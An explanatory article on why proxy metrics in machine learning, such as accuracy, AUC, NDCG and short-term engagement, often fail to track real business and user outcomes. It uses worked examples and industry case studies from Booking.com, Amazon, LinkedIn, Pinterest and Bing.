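# The gap between proxy metrics and real outcomes in deployed machine-learning systems

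## Proxy metrics and the outcomes they stand for

A proxy metric is a number that people measure or optimise because the result it stands for is slow, costly or impossible to measure directly. Exam marks stand in for learning, and blood pressure for the risk of a stroke. Machine learning, the building of programs that learn to predict from examples instead of following hand-written rules, runs on such numbers from end to end. The engineers of a video service may want subscribers who are glad they joined, but what they can compute this afternoon is how often a model mispredicted last month's viewing. The result that a team wants its system to bring about is the target outcome. (Technology companies usually call their measure of it the north star metric.)

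A better proxy score often comes with a better outcome, which is why teams keep using proxies, but the two can diverge. Understanding where they diverge requires knowing what the common scores measure, and one example can illustrate most of them. A streaming company has 1,000 subscribers, 30 of whom will cancel next month, and it wants to find those 30 in time to make them an offer.

### Scores on stored data

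The company has records of what past subscribers watched, how often they logged in, and whether they cancelled. A model turns each record into a probability of cancelling. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, to reduce the training loss, which measures how poorly these probabilities fit the records. A common choice is log loss, which for each subscriber is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. For a subscriber who cancelled, the loss is 0.11 if the model gave cancellation a 90% chance and 2.30 if it gave 10%. The training loss is the average over all the records.

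The company would care more about the error rate, the share of subscribers the model puts in the wrong class, than about the log loss itself. But training works by moving each of the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A step that small may change a subscriber's probability from 0.31 to 0.32, but it will seldom move anyone from the wrong class to the right one, so the error rate mostly stays flat and gives the procedure no slope to follow. The *Introduction* of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives this difficulty as a reason for optimising a substitute. That substitute is the first proxy, and it is in place before there is a model to evaluate.

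A model can also fit its training records too closely, learning chance patterns that will not recur. Engineers therefore hold back part of the data and score the trained model on it. This is offline evaluation, which means scoring a model on stored data or fixed test cases without exposing users to it. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's engineering practice, Zinkevich advises splitting the data by date, so that a model trained on records up to 5 January is tested on records from 6 January onwards.

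The most familiar offline score is accuracy, the share of predictions that are right. On the 1,000 subscribers it misleads badly. A model that predicts no cancellations at all is right about the 970 who stay and wrong about 30, so it is 97% accurate, and it is useless. Suppose another model flags 100 people, and 20 of them are among the 30 who will leave. It has raised 80 false alarms and missed 10 leavers, which makes it right about 910 people, or 91% accurate. Yet it lets the company reach 20 people who are about to leave, where ringing 100 subscribers at random would reach about three. (Whether an offer would keep any of them is another matter.)

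Accuracy gives a false alarm and a missed leaver equal weight, and when leavers are rare, missing every one of them barely lowers it. In its course material, Google advises against using accuracy for such imbalanced data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Leaders Should Know About Measuring AI Project Value* gives the example of a bank with 100 million card transactions a year, of which one in a thousand is fraudulent. Each fraud the bank misses costs it $500, and each legitimate payment it blocks costs $100 in lost business. Approving everything is 99.9% accurate and loses $50 million a year. The fraud model is only 99.8% accurate, so it makes about twice as many mistakes, but most of them are blocked legitimate payments, which cost less, and the bank saves $16 million. These costs are assumptions, and a real bank would have some trouble estimating the cost of annoying a customer, but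 even a rough estimate is better than implicitly assuming that both mistakes cost the same.

AUC, the "area under the curve", avoids this fault. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Here, that means giving a subscriber who will cancel a higher risk score than one who will stay. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.0 and coin-flipping has 0.5, as Google's *Classification* explains. The model that predicts no cancellations gives everyone the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. The model with 100 flags has an AUC of 0.79, if a flag counts as a high score and ties count as half. AUC therefore puts the two models in the right order, where accuracy reversed them. AUC does not set a cutoff, so the company must still decide whether to phone 50 people or 300, based on what a call costs and what a subscriber is worth.

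Search engines and recommender systems (programs that choose which films, songs or products to show) produce ordered lists, usually scored with NDCG, or normalised discounted cumulative gain. NDCG is the sum of the items' relevance, each divided by a discount that grows with its position in the list, divided by the same sum for the best possible order. With the usual logarithmic discount and only one relevant film, the score is 1 if that film comes first, 0.63 if second and 0.5 if third. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) lists NDCG at a cut-off, which covers only the top few places, among the measures researchers often use. Relevance is also a proxy, because offline evaluation of recommenders relies on interaction data that a platform has already collected, according to *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026). In practice,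 a relevant film is therefore one that somebody clicked, watched or rated.

All of these scores are aggregate metrics that average a model's performance over many cases into one number, so two models with the same AUC may fail on different people.

### Experiments on live users

An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, any difference in behavior beyond what chance would produce must come from the product version.

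Suppose the streaming company has grown, and gives a new version to 10,000 subscribers while another 10,000 keep the old one. Over the next month, 280 people cancel in the new group and 300 in the old, so the cancellation rate is 0.2 percentage points lower with the new version. But two groups of this size would differ a little by chance even if the versions were identical. Analysts express that uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests, 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect. Here the interval runs from a fall of 0.67 points to a rise of 0.27, so the new version may have reduced cancellations substantially, had no effect, or increased them somewhat.

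Larger groups narrow the interval, though at a steep price. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, a paper on experiments at Netflix, gives the standard formula for the number of users needed in each group:

2 × (z + 0.84)² × variance ÷ effect²

Here z is the threshold for calling a result significant (1.96 for a 95% interval), and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For an event that happens to 3% of people, the variance is 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.029. To detect a fall in cancellations from 3% to 2.9%, the company needs about 456,000 subscribers in each group. To detect a fall to 2.97%, it needs 5.1 million, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. By contrast, about 25,000 users in each group are enough to detect a rise from 20% to 21% in the share who click on a recommendation.

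### The chain of stand-ins

Training loss stands in for the offline score, which stands in for short-term engagement, or how much people use a product over a short period, measured in clicks, messages or time spent. Engagement stands in for long-term retention, the share of users still using the product after a set period, and retention stands in for benefit to the user.

*Optimizing things* (2014), a practitioner's essay on recommender systems, takes a company's ultimate goal to be shareholder value. Engineers cannot compute how shareholder value changes with a model's settings, so they look for a substitute that correlates with it, is easy to test separately, is quick to measure and has little noise. The model's own training objective is by far the quickest to measure, the least noisy and the easiest to test, but it correlates least with shareholder value. Metrics between the two involve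 much the same tradeoff.

Teams score models offline before testing them live because an engineer can retrain and rescore a model many times while one A/B test runs, without exposing users to bad candidates. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* describes using offline evaluation to weed out weak models before live tests and user studies, which take much more planning, time and money. Most university researchers have to rely on offline evaluation because they have no platform to experiment on. *Optimizing things* estimates that a team learns only roughly one bit of information from a two-week live test, namely which version won.

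Teams use engagement as a proxy for retention partly because retention takes longer to measure. A typical experiment at a large technology company runs for one or two weeks on a small share of traffic, according to *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023). That is too short to measure retention over months. In *When Proxy Metrics Break*, which describes practice at Spotify, Schultzberg estimates that a team can run a dozen experiments in the time it takes to measure one cycle of retention.

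Teams also use proxies because real outcomes are noisy, and waiting does not fix that. Chou points out that a subscription service can see who is still a member when an experiment ends, but the vast majority of changes move retention too little to detect except in very large tests. Even outcomes that soon follow a click can be hard to measure for the same reason. In one Netflix programme of 15 tests comparing 50 variants, clicks were the proxy for plays. About 60% of the variants had a statistically significant effect on clicks and only about 25% on plays, although the median test had some 5 million users in each group.

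Zito and colleagues compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommender system. The most sensitive metrics, those that most often showed a significant effect, tended to be the ones whose effects correlated least with effects on the long-term north star. The short-term value of the north star was the least sensitive metric and the best correlated. A team that picks a metric because it gives quick, clear answers will therefore tend to pick one that tracks its long-term goal less closely.

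Benefit to the user poses a different difficulty, because logs never record it. Zinkevich advises engineers not to have a model work out whether users are happy or whether the product improves their well-being. He recommends proxies instead, reasoning that a satisfied user will visit again tomorrow. For well-being he offers no metric and relies on human judgement. Retention is an imperfect proxy for satisfaction, because a subscriber who stays may simply have forgotten to cancel.

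Hall (2016), in *The preoccupation with test error in applied machine learning*, argued that companies should choose models by how much money they make, which companies can measure, because test error is only a proxy for it. This is sound advice for purchases, which are quick to record, but revenue is a proxy too. Kohavi, Tang and Xu, in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on A/B testing, observe that a search engine judged on revenue alone could fill its pages with advertisements. Microsoft's search engine Bing therefore weighs revenue against measures of user experience, such as the number of sessions per user.

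The links between a proxy metric and the outcome it stands for do not all fail together, and early in a product's life they may hardly fail at all. Zinkevich reports that nearly every metric rises in the first phase of a project, including those nobody is optimising, and that metrics start to conflict once the easy gains are gone. He illustrates the later phase with an invented engineer, Alice, who wants to predict better which apps people will install. She adds a feature to her model, which lowers the log loss and raises the install rate in a live experiment. But someone at the launch meeting notices that daily active users have fallen by 5%, and the team decides not to launch.

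### Three questions about a proxy

When a team says that a proxy "predicts" the outcome it cares about, it may be making any of three claims. Spotify's *Lesson 4*, part of a course on experimentation, has a made-up example that separates them. Users who press the "like" button on songs have 90-day retention 40% higher than users who do not, so a team adopts the number of liked songs as its proxy for retention. One can then ask:

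1. Does the proxy correlate with the outcome across users? Do people who like more songs stay longer?
2. Does changing the proxy change the outcome? If a redesign leads a given listener to like more songs, will that listener stay longer?
3. Does the relation survive optimisation? After a year of features built to raise the number of likes, do likes still go with staying?

User records can show whether liking songs correlates with retention, but not whether one causes the other, since keen listeners might both like songs and stay whatever the designers did. Testing for cause calls for experiments. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) judges a proxy by how closely a change's measured effect on it tracks the change's true effect on the long-term outcome, over many past tests. A short-term measure that tracks the outcome in this way is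 a surrogate. Even a causal link may hold only over part of the range. Schultzberg suggests that liking songs might improve retention up to a point and do nothing for a listener who has already liked hundreds.

Goodhart's law addresses the question about optimisation. It is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target. In Spotify's example, the team makes the like button three times larger and prompts for a like after every song. Likes rise by 60%, but 90-day retention does not change.

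## Why a better offline score can leave live results unchanged

Offline scores are a good way to choose models for live tests only if models that score better on stored data also tend to do better with users. Amazon and the travel site Booking.com have each checked this on their own models, and their results at first seem to conflict.

### Two comparisons of offline and live results

*150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) draws lessons from about 150 applications of machine learning at Booking.com. For 23 pairs of models, it compares the gain in the offline score with the gain in business. Each pair consisted of a model that had already proved its value in a live experiment and a new model meant to replace it. The offline gain was the relative difference in AUC for models that classify, and in mean reciprocal rank for models that rank. (The reciprocal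 rank is one divided by the position of the first relevant item, so it is 0.33 if that item comes third.) The business gain was the relative difference in a measure such as the conversion rate, the share of visitors who book, when the two models ran against each other in a randomised experiment.

Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports a correlation of −0.1 between offline gains and business gains, where 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relation and 0 no linear relation. Pairs with larger offline gains therefore did not tend to have larger business gains. The sample was small, at 23 pairs, and the standard formula gives a 90% confidence interval of about −0.44 to 0.26. The comparison could have missed a weak positive relation, but a strong one is unlikely.

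In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested whether shoppers using Amazon's product search buy more from the results of ranking models that score higher offline. They had live results for 114 pairs of models, which Amazon had obtained by interleaving. Interleaving shows each shopper a single list that merges two models' results, then compares sales of the products taken from each model's results. Because every shopper tests both models, the method is orders of magnitude more sensitive than an A/B test.

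The team then computed 36 offline metrics on about two million stored queries. One was NDCG over the top ten places, with a product counted as relevant if a shopper bought it. The model that scored better on this metric also won live in 107 of the 114 pairs (94%), and in 97% of the 101 pairs where the live difference was statistically significant.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because picking the better of two models requires only the direction of the change, whereas a correlation depends on the size of the gains. Suppose three new models improve the offline score by 1%, 2% and 3% over the existing model, and raise sales by 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.5%. Each new model beats the existing one on both measures, yet the correlation between the two sets of gains is exactly zero. A team therefore can't use Amazon's result to estimate how much a better ranking will earn, but it may still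 find offline scores useful for rejecting bad models, despite Booking.com's result. Bernardi and colleagues treat the offline score as a health check.

The studies also differ in how noisy their measurements are. Random error in the measured business gains pulls a correlation towards zero. If half of the variation in those gains were due to chance, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.21 on average, and 23 pairs are too few to distinguish that from zero. Amazon's live measurements are more sensitive, so they have less of this problem.

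The most instructive difference is in what the models predicted. Amazon's best offline metrics and its live result both measured purchases in product search. Booking.com pooled models with very different tasks, such as predicting whether a traveller's dates are flexible or choosing a page layout, and judged them by their effect on the business. A model may become much better at identifying flexible travellers without making any of them more likely to book.

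Amazon's own data show how much the choice of label (the answer a model has to predict) matters. Wang and colleagues also tried scores based on each product's estimated purchase probability (purchases divided by appearances, corrected for position on the page), and agreement with the live winner fell to between 62% and 75%. Yet these scores were among the best at telling models apart offline, and with some versions more than 99% of all possible pairs of models differed significantly. The most sensitive live metrics in the comparison by Zito and colleagues had the same weakness.

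### What the logs leave out

Stored data contain people's reactions to what the old system displayed. If the system rarely displayed a product, few people could click on it, however good it was. Researchers call the resulting distortion exposure bias.

Suppose a shop's system displayed product A 900 times and product B 100 times, and shoppers clicked on A 45 times and on B 8 times. A simple offline test treats each clicked product as the right answer, so a model that always recommends A scores 85% (45 of the 53 clicks), and one that always recommends B scores 15%. The test favours A because A was displayed more often, even though shoppers who saw B were more likely to click on it (8%, compared with 5% for A).

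Inverse propensity scoring corrects for this by reweighting the log. ("Propensity" here means the probability that the old system would display an item.) It estimates the reward from a new system as the average, over all logged displays, of

reward × new system's probability of displaying the item ÷ old system's probability of displaying it

The reward is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and the old system displayed A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. For a new system that always displays B, each click on B counts as 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 clicks and clicks on A count as 0, so the estimate is 8 × 10 ÷ 1,000, or 8%. For a system that always displays A, each click on A counts as 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11 clicks, and the estimate is 45 × 1.11 ÷ 1,000, or 5%. The estimate for a system that displays each product half the time is 6.5%. These estimates correctly rank the system that always displays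 B highest.

The method's weakness is its variance. The estimate for B rests on eight clicks, each multiplied by ten, so its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 2.8 percentage points, against 0.7 for A. The gap between 8% and 5% is only about as large as this noise, so a careful analyst would conclude only that B looks promising and deserves more displays. If the old system had displayed B once in a thousand times, each click would have counted as a thousand, and if it had never displayed B, there would have been no data on B to reweight.

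The problem is much worse for ranked lists. A shop can make about 10³⁰ ordered lists of ten from 1,000 products, so the list that a new model proposes will almost never be in the log. Engineers can limit the largest weights, which reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, consider this trade-off a barrier to using such methods at scale.

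Uncorrected offline tests tend to reward models for recommending what is already popular. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, in *Methodological Issues in Recommender Systems Research*, found an extreme case in data from Epinions, a product review site. Recommending the same most popular items to everybody gave an NDCG of 0.45 over the top ten places. The neural network under study reached 0.36 and simpler personalised methods scored even lower, but few people would conclude from this that a shop should stop personalising its recommendations.

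*Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric* (Kasalický, Alves and Kordík, 2023) compared offline and live results for five versions of a recommender on each of five live sites: a liquor shop, a pet store, a fashion shop, a supplier of African goods and a video service. The offline metric was ordinary recall, the share of the items a person interacted with that the model placed in its top few recommendations. The live metric was the click-through rate over 18 days, counting the share of recommendations that led to a click within ten minutes. The version with the highest recall had the best click-through rate 12.9% of the time, compared with 20% for a version chosen at random.

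They then made two changes to the metric. First, the model had to predict each interaction using only earlier ones, as it must in live use. The usual test also lets it use later ones. Second, correctly recommending a popular item earned less credit. At the best setting, a correct recommendation earned about a quarter as much credit as one for an item a hundred times less popular. Stronger penalties did not keep improving the results. The revised metric selected the best version 34.3% of the time.

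That is a real improvement on 12.9%, but it is still wrong about two times in three, and the evidence is limited. The percentages correspond to 9 and 24 successes out of 70 combinations of five sites and 14 list lengths, and those combinations share only 25 models. Kasalický and colleagues also identified the best setting using the same live results on which they report its success, which tends to overstate how well it works.

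### Improvements that few users notice

Even an offline gain that carries over fully to live use may affect few users. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a Japanese slide presentation on the Booking.com paper, gives the example of a model that is right 80% of the time. A new version corrects half of the old one's errors and makes new errors in 5% of cases. If the model gives yes-or-no answers, accuracy rises to 85%, but the two versions give different answers in only 15% of cases, so the other 85% of users see no change.

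A live test that averages over all users then has to detect an effect on only 15% of them. If the booking rate among the affected users rises by one percentage point, the overall rate rises by only 0.15 points. To address this, Booking.com runs both models on the same cases and compares only users for whom the models' answers differ. Including everybody would take almost seven times as much traffic, according to the sample-size formula for A/B tests. As models get better, though, they disagree less often, Data Science Central notes, so fewer users are left to test on.

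Some of the 15% are worse off, because one user gets a new mistake for every two whose answer improves. If each new mistake loses twice as many bookings as each correction gains, the five extra points of accuracy add no bookings. Users may also find new mistakes more annoying than the ones they were used to, though both count equally towards accuracy.

Many offline gains are far smaller than five points. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a new model that orders posts on LinkedIn. The engineers could feed measures such as a post's popularity through the whole model or add them near the end, which takes less computation. Moving a third of the measures added near the end to the start raised AUC by 0.04% for predicting whether a member would linger on a post. An A/B test found no difference on the main live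 metrics.

Conversely, an aggregate metric may hardly move when a model improves in the few places that matter. Pinterest, a site where people save pictures, uses a model to decide whether to fetch shopping products when someone opens a picture. The company acts on whether the model's score is above or below a cutoff, so its decisions depend on whether the model is right near that cutoff, not on how well it orders all requests. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the base model already had an AUC of 0.97 on one of its main tasks, and that a model about five times as large had almost the same AUC.

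When the Pinterest team trained the larger model differently, its AUC for predicting shopping sessions fell slightly. But of the 50 requests it rated most likely to lead to a shopping session, 22% more did so than with the base model. That difference is at most nine requests, so it is stronger evidence that AUC can miss useful changes than that the model was better.

### Value that runs out

A model's offline score can also keep improving when users already find what they need. Suppose a travel site lists the hotel that a customer would choose in third position, and the customer scrolls down and books it. A better model lists the same hotel first. The reciprocal rank triples, from 0.33 to 1, but the site still gets one booking. The customer saves a few seconds, a small benefit that the booking rate does not measure.

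Bernardi and colleagues call this saturation. Their comparison made it likely, because every new model in the 23 pairs had to beat one that had already won a live experiment and had often made the easy gains. A company replacing hand-written rules with its first recommender could well see a closer link between offline and business gains, but we can't tell from Booking.com's 23 pairs.

Changing the task may then help more than improving the model. The blog summary *150 successful machine learning models* mentions a model of travellers' preferences that Booking.com first built on clicks. The engineers later switched to predicting preferences from the text of guests' reviews. Comparing two click models offline would not have led them to this change, because both models would have had the same prediction target.

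### Predicting the wrong thing

One of Booking.com's models, trained to predict clicks, learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a customer was viewing. Customers clicked on these hotels, presumably to compare them, and had more and more nearly identical options to choose between. The model did well at the task it was trained for, but the conversion rate fell.

Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes to travellers, had a milder version of this problem. *Applying deep learning to Airbnb search* (Haldar et al., 2019) describes the company's move to neural networks, including one model that increased long views of listings but did not increase bookings. People may spend a long time looking at a treehouse or a villa they could never afford, so a long view of such a home is weak evidence that they will book it.

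Sometimes the label is fine for one part of a product and misleading for the whole. Hou and colleagues compared requests for which Pinterest fetched shopping products with requests for which it did not, after assigning them at random. People saved a shopping item on 2.22% of requests with the products and 1.50% without, a rise of almost half. But they saved anything at all on 33.97% of requests with the products, down from 34.87%. A model that learned only from shopping saves would recommend more shopping products, and Pinterest would end up with slightly fewer saves overall. (The data came from a sample that Pinterest had weighted towards people and pictures with more shopping activity, so the loss among its other users may differ.)

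These cases call for a better label, and Amazon's experience suggests using one close to the result itself, such as purchases if the aim is purchases. But bookings are much rarer than long views, so they give a model fewer examples to learn from, which is usually why a team chose long views.

### Predictions that unsettle people

Another possible reason, suggested by Bernardi and colleagues, is that very accurate predictions may disturb customers. They call this the "uncanny valley", a term that originally described the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. Their example is a recommender that predicted travellers' next destinations. Someone who has told nobody about a planned trip may find it unsettling when a website suggests it.

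This explanation is plausible, but it has less evidence behind it than the others. A live test records that a customer left without booking, but not whether the customer was uneasy, distracted or not planning a trip. To tell these apart, researchers would need interviews, or an experiment that varied how obvious the prediction was while keeping its accuracy the same.

### Faults in the test and in the live code

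For all the causes so far, we have assumed that the offline test measured the model correctly and that the company deployed the model it tested. Both assumptions fail more often than one might expect.

When LinkedIn completely rewrote its ranking model, it also had to change the code that prepared the model's inputs. The old system had used one set of Java programs to prepare data for both training and live use. The new one ran on different software that could not share those programs, and the training data and live data began to differ. A model may then receive, for example, a count of likes in the live system that does not match the count it learned from. It will still score every post without crashing, but users will get slightly worse recommendations.

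Hertel and colleagues caught such errors by taking sessions that the live system had already scored and scoring them again offline. The two scores should agree when the model and data are the same, but they often did not, and the engineers found numerous bugs in the live code by comparing them. This check needs no A/B test and probably takes the least work of any remedy for the problems in this section.

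Another fault was in the training data. The model learned from members' histories, which contained several posts from the same visit to LinkedIn. Someone who lingers for more than 15 seconds on one post is more likely to linger on the next, so the model could predict a member's behaviour partly from what they had done a moment earlier. That information is missing in live use because the model has to order the posts before the member has reacted to any of them. The engineers solved this by shuffling the posts within each visit, which stopped the model from relying on their order.

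They also had to change how they tested. To save computing power, LinkedIn trained on all posts that received a click but only a tenth of those that did not. Testing on the same thinned-out data inflated the AUC and made it a worse guide to live results, so the team tested on the full data instead. (Dropping negative cases purely at random would leave AUC unchanged on average. But posts without a click are not a random sample of the posts that a member failed to linger on.)

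After these corrections, the new model raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52% in live use, although new members showed no significant change. An earlier candidate described each post in words and used a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, to predict whether the member would click. Its offline results were promising, but it never beat the existing system in live use. The cause was the written descriptions rather than a bug. They conveyed poorly how close two people were, so the model did well on posts from strangers but badly on posts from a member's own contacts.

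Offline gains reported in academic research can come from weak comparisons or flawed testing. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined 18 new recommendation methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. When the team tuned simpler methods with the same care, those methods often outperformed six of the seven. In more than one paper, researchers had also used the test data to adjust the new method's settings, which makes its score higher than it would be on new data. A company that adopted such a method for its published gain might see no live improvement because the method had no real offline advantage.

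An accurate model may also be slow, and offline scores do not usually measure speed. Booking.com lost bookings when it deliberately delayed its pages, so a model's slower answers can cancel out the benefit of its accuracy.

### Offline scores that do predict live results

One response is to find out which offline metrics predict live results for a particular product. That usually means running several models live, which are expensive for a large company to build and maintain. Wilm and Normann did it with one model at OTTO, a German online shop. During training they repeatedly drew random weights for two goals, predicting clicks and predicting orders, and gave the weights to the model as part of its input. They could then shift the trained model towards clicks or orders by changing the weights, without retraining it.

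The researchers divided OTTO's users at random into five groups and gave each group a different setting for two weeks in 2024. The groups received about 26.5 million recommendations in all. One offline metric was recall over the top 20, here the share of clicked products that the model had ranked in its top 20. The other was a new metric called order density, the share of those correctly ranked products that customers went on to order. Multiplying the two gives the share of all clicks in the test data where the model had ranked the product in its top 20 and the customer then ordered it.

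| Offline metric | Live result | Change in live result for a 1% rise in the metric | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Click-through rate | +0.90% | +0.87% to +0.93% |
| Recall | Orders per click | −0.20% | −0.37% to −0.04% |
| Order density | Orders per click | +1.26% | +0.33% to +2.19% |
| Recall × order density | Units sold | +0.76% | +0.56% to +0.97% |

Higher recall brought more clicks, but a smaller share of those clicks led to an order. OTTO still sold more units with higher recall because the extra clicks more than offset the lower order rate. At another shop, the lower order rate might outweigh the extra clicks, especially if the shop pays for each click.

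The intervals are narrow because they are calculated by treating millions of recommendations as separate observations, but the experiment compared only five settings of one model. It shows that these metrics track live results as OTTO shifts that model's emphasis from orders towards clicks. It is much weaker evidence that an entirely different model with higher recall would also get better live results, which is what a team choosing between models wants to know.

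Pinterest instead made its logs suitable for offline testing. On a small share of its traffic, it decides at random, with equal probability, whether to fetch shopping products for each request. Suppose the engineers want to test a rule that fetches products only when the model predicts at least a 1% chance of a successful shopping session. They keep the requests in the random log where the decision matched the rule, and add up what those users did. Hou and colleagues call this replay, and it is the simplest form of inverse propensity scoring. Each logged decision had a probability of one half, so every request they keep counts double and no single click can dominate the result.

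With a cutoff of about 1%, replay predicted a 64.6% fall in how often the system would fetch shopping products, and the live fall was 64.4%. It predicted a 10.1% fall in impressions (displays of recommended items), and the live fall was 11.3%. Across the six cutoffs the team compared, the forecasts for both measures were within 1.2 percentage points of the live figures.

But these are the easiest things to forecast. How often the system fetches products depends almost entirely on the rule itself, so a good forecast of it is little evidence of how people will react. Impressions also follow fairly directly from the rule. For clicks, replay predicted the right direction but with more noise, and for whole sessions the team uses it only as a guide to the trend. Pinterest could also test its rule this way because there were only two options, fetching or not fetching. A random log that covered every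 possible ordering of ten products would be impossibly large, and most of its lists would be terrible.

Replay forecasts usually disagreed with live results for the kind of rule Pinterest would ideally use, which fetches shopping products when they raise the chance of a good outcome. Such a rule subtracts the predicted chance without the products from the predicted chance with them, so the errors in both predictions carry into the result. Where there are few comparable requests, the model may even get the sign of the difference wrong. Pinterest therefore based its main production rule on the predicted chance of success with shopping products present, even though some of those successes would have happened without them. It uses replay to choose the cutoff, then runs a live experiment to see whether users benefit.

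## When short-term engagement and long-term retention disagree

A live experiment measures what users do while it runs, usually for a week or two. Over the following year, the effect of the change being tested may grow, shrink or reverse. In a sign reversal, a change helps in the short run and harms in the long run, or the other way around. Several companies have documented sign reversals, which are probably uncommon, though nobody has measured how often they occur.

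### Why effects change over time

Users need time to learn what a product is like. Someone who clicks on a misleading headline counts as engaged that day, and may fall for several more before deciding the site isn't worth opening. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, measured this kind of learning among Google Search users. Under each of ten changes to the ad system, users' willingness to click on ads moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly.

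To separate what users have learned from the direct effect of a change, experimenters go back to treating both groups alike and keep measuring. Any difference beyond chance must then come from what the users experienced earlier. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports such differences at Bing. After one 47-day test ended, the two groups went on using the search engine at different rates for about three weeks. A bug gave one group a very bad experience, and that group had still not fully recovered three months later.

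A new feature can get extra clicks at first just because it is new. When Microsoft made the Hotmail link on its MSN home page open a new window, users clicked on the link more, probably because the window surprised them and they tried it again. The increase later shrank but did not disappear. A redesigned menu can look worse at first than it is, because experienced users are slower until they get used to it.

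*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026), a paper on experiments at large online platforms, adds two more causes. First, a discount may raise bookings in March partly by attracting people who would otherwise have booked in May, which lowers May's bookings. Second, good content can run out. A recommender that starts with the titles a viewer is most likely to enjoy may do very well in the first week and have nothing as good left to show in the second month.

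A little arithmetic shows when a delayed effect reverses the result. Suppose a change raises daily visits by 1% at once, while users slowly learn to visit less, which will eventually cost 2%. Suppose also that the loss takes a month to reach half its final size. (That is about the pace Sigerson and colleagues report for the effect of ranking changes on daily users of social media.) If the learning follows an exponential curve, then after t months

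effect = 1% − 2% × (1 − 2⁻ᵗ)

A two-week test would find a gain of about 0.4%. The gain would be gone after one month, and after a year the change would reduce visits by 1%. But if users learned to visit only 0.5% less, the gain would shrink from 1% to 0.5% and never turn into a loss. A reversal requires a delayed effect that is opposite to the immediate one and larger, which is one reason to expect reversals to be uncommon.

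### The Bing ranking bug

A bug in one of Bing's experiments gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had set the company's share of all searches and its revenue per search as long-term goals, so the bug looked like a success by those measures.

Kohavi and colleagues explain both increases by the poor results. People who did not find what they wanted had to search again. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads were now more relevant by comparison. To find a measure that would not reward such a bug, the team split up the number of queries:

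queries per user = sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends when the user has been inactive for 30 minutes. Suppose a typical user has 20 sessions a month with two queries in each, for a total of 40. Search results then get worse, so the user needs 2.4 queries per session but at first still returns for 19 sessions. Total queries rise 14%, to 45.6. If the user later drops to 16 sessions, the total falls to 38.4, below the original 40. Sessions per user fell from the start, but the extra queries in each session initially hid the harm by raising the total.

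This is why Bing weighs sessions per user against revenue. Queries per session is harder to use because a fall may mean that people found their answers sooner or that they gave up.

Sessions per user is also hard to measure precisely. A longer test narrows the confidence interval for most metrics, but barely narrows it for the percentage change in sessions per user. Differences between heavy and light users grow over time, which cancels most of the benefit of the extra data. The remedy is to put more users in the test each day.

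Kohavi and colleagues inferred the bug's long-run harm from the general rule that customers leave a worse service. Song, Shi and Fu (2013) measured this kind of harm in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*. For 47 days in early 2011, a search engine that Sigerson and colleagues identify as Bing deliberately used an older, worse ranking model (its NDCG was about three points lower) for half of 2.2 million users. Queries per session rose by more than 2% on the first day. Sessions per user also rose slightly for three days, then fell, and the cumulative fall took almost two weeks to become statistically significant.

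Across the whole experiment, users with the old, worse model searched on only 0.3% fewer days and were no more likely to leave altogether. But most of them hardly noticed a difference, because many searches still gave the same top results. Song and colleagues looked separately at about 5,000 users in each group who had made at least one search on which the old model did much worse. Among those with the old model, sessions fell by about 5% in the first few days and by up to 20% later. The number of different queries they made rose for about a week and then dropped below that of the comparison group.

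Their remaining searches were also easier. Searches for a known site, such as "facebook", grew from about 40% of their queries to as much as 64%. They had probably taken their harder questions to another search engine, although this could not be confirmed from Bing's logs. A company that counted only the users who left would have missed this change.

### Reversals at Facebook and YouTube

The other well-known reversals took longer to appear. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects two of them, and *Analytics at Meta* (2023) describes the one about notifications.

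| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends users only a few notifications | Time spent falls | Use is higher than in the comparison group after one year |
| Facebook ranks posts with fewer quality signals | Impressions are up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity is lower after two years |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time is down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time has recovered after three months and is higher than in the comparison group |

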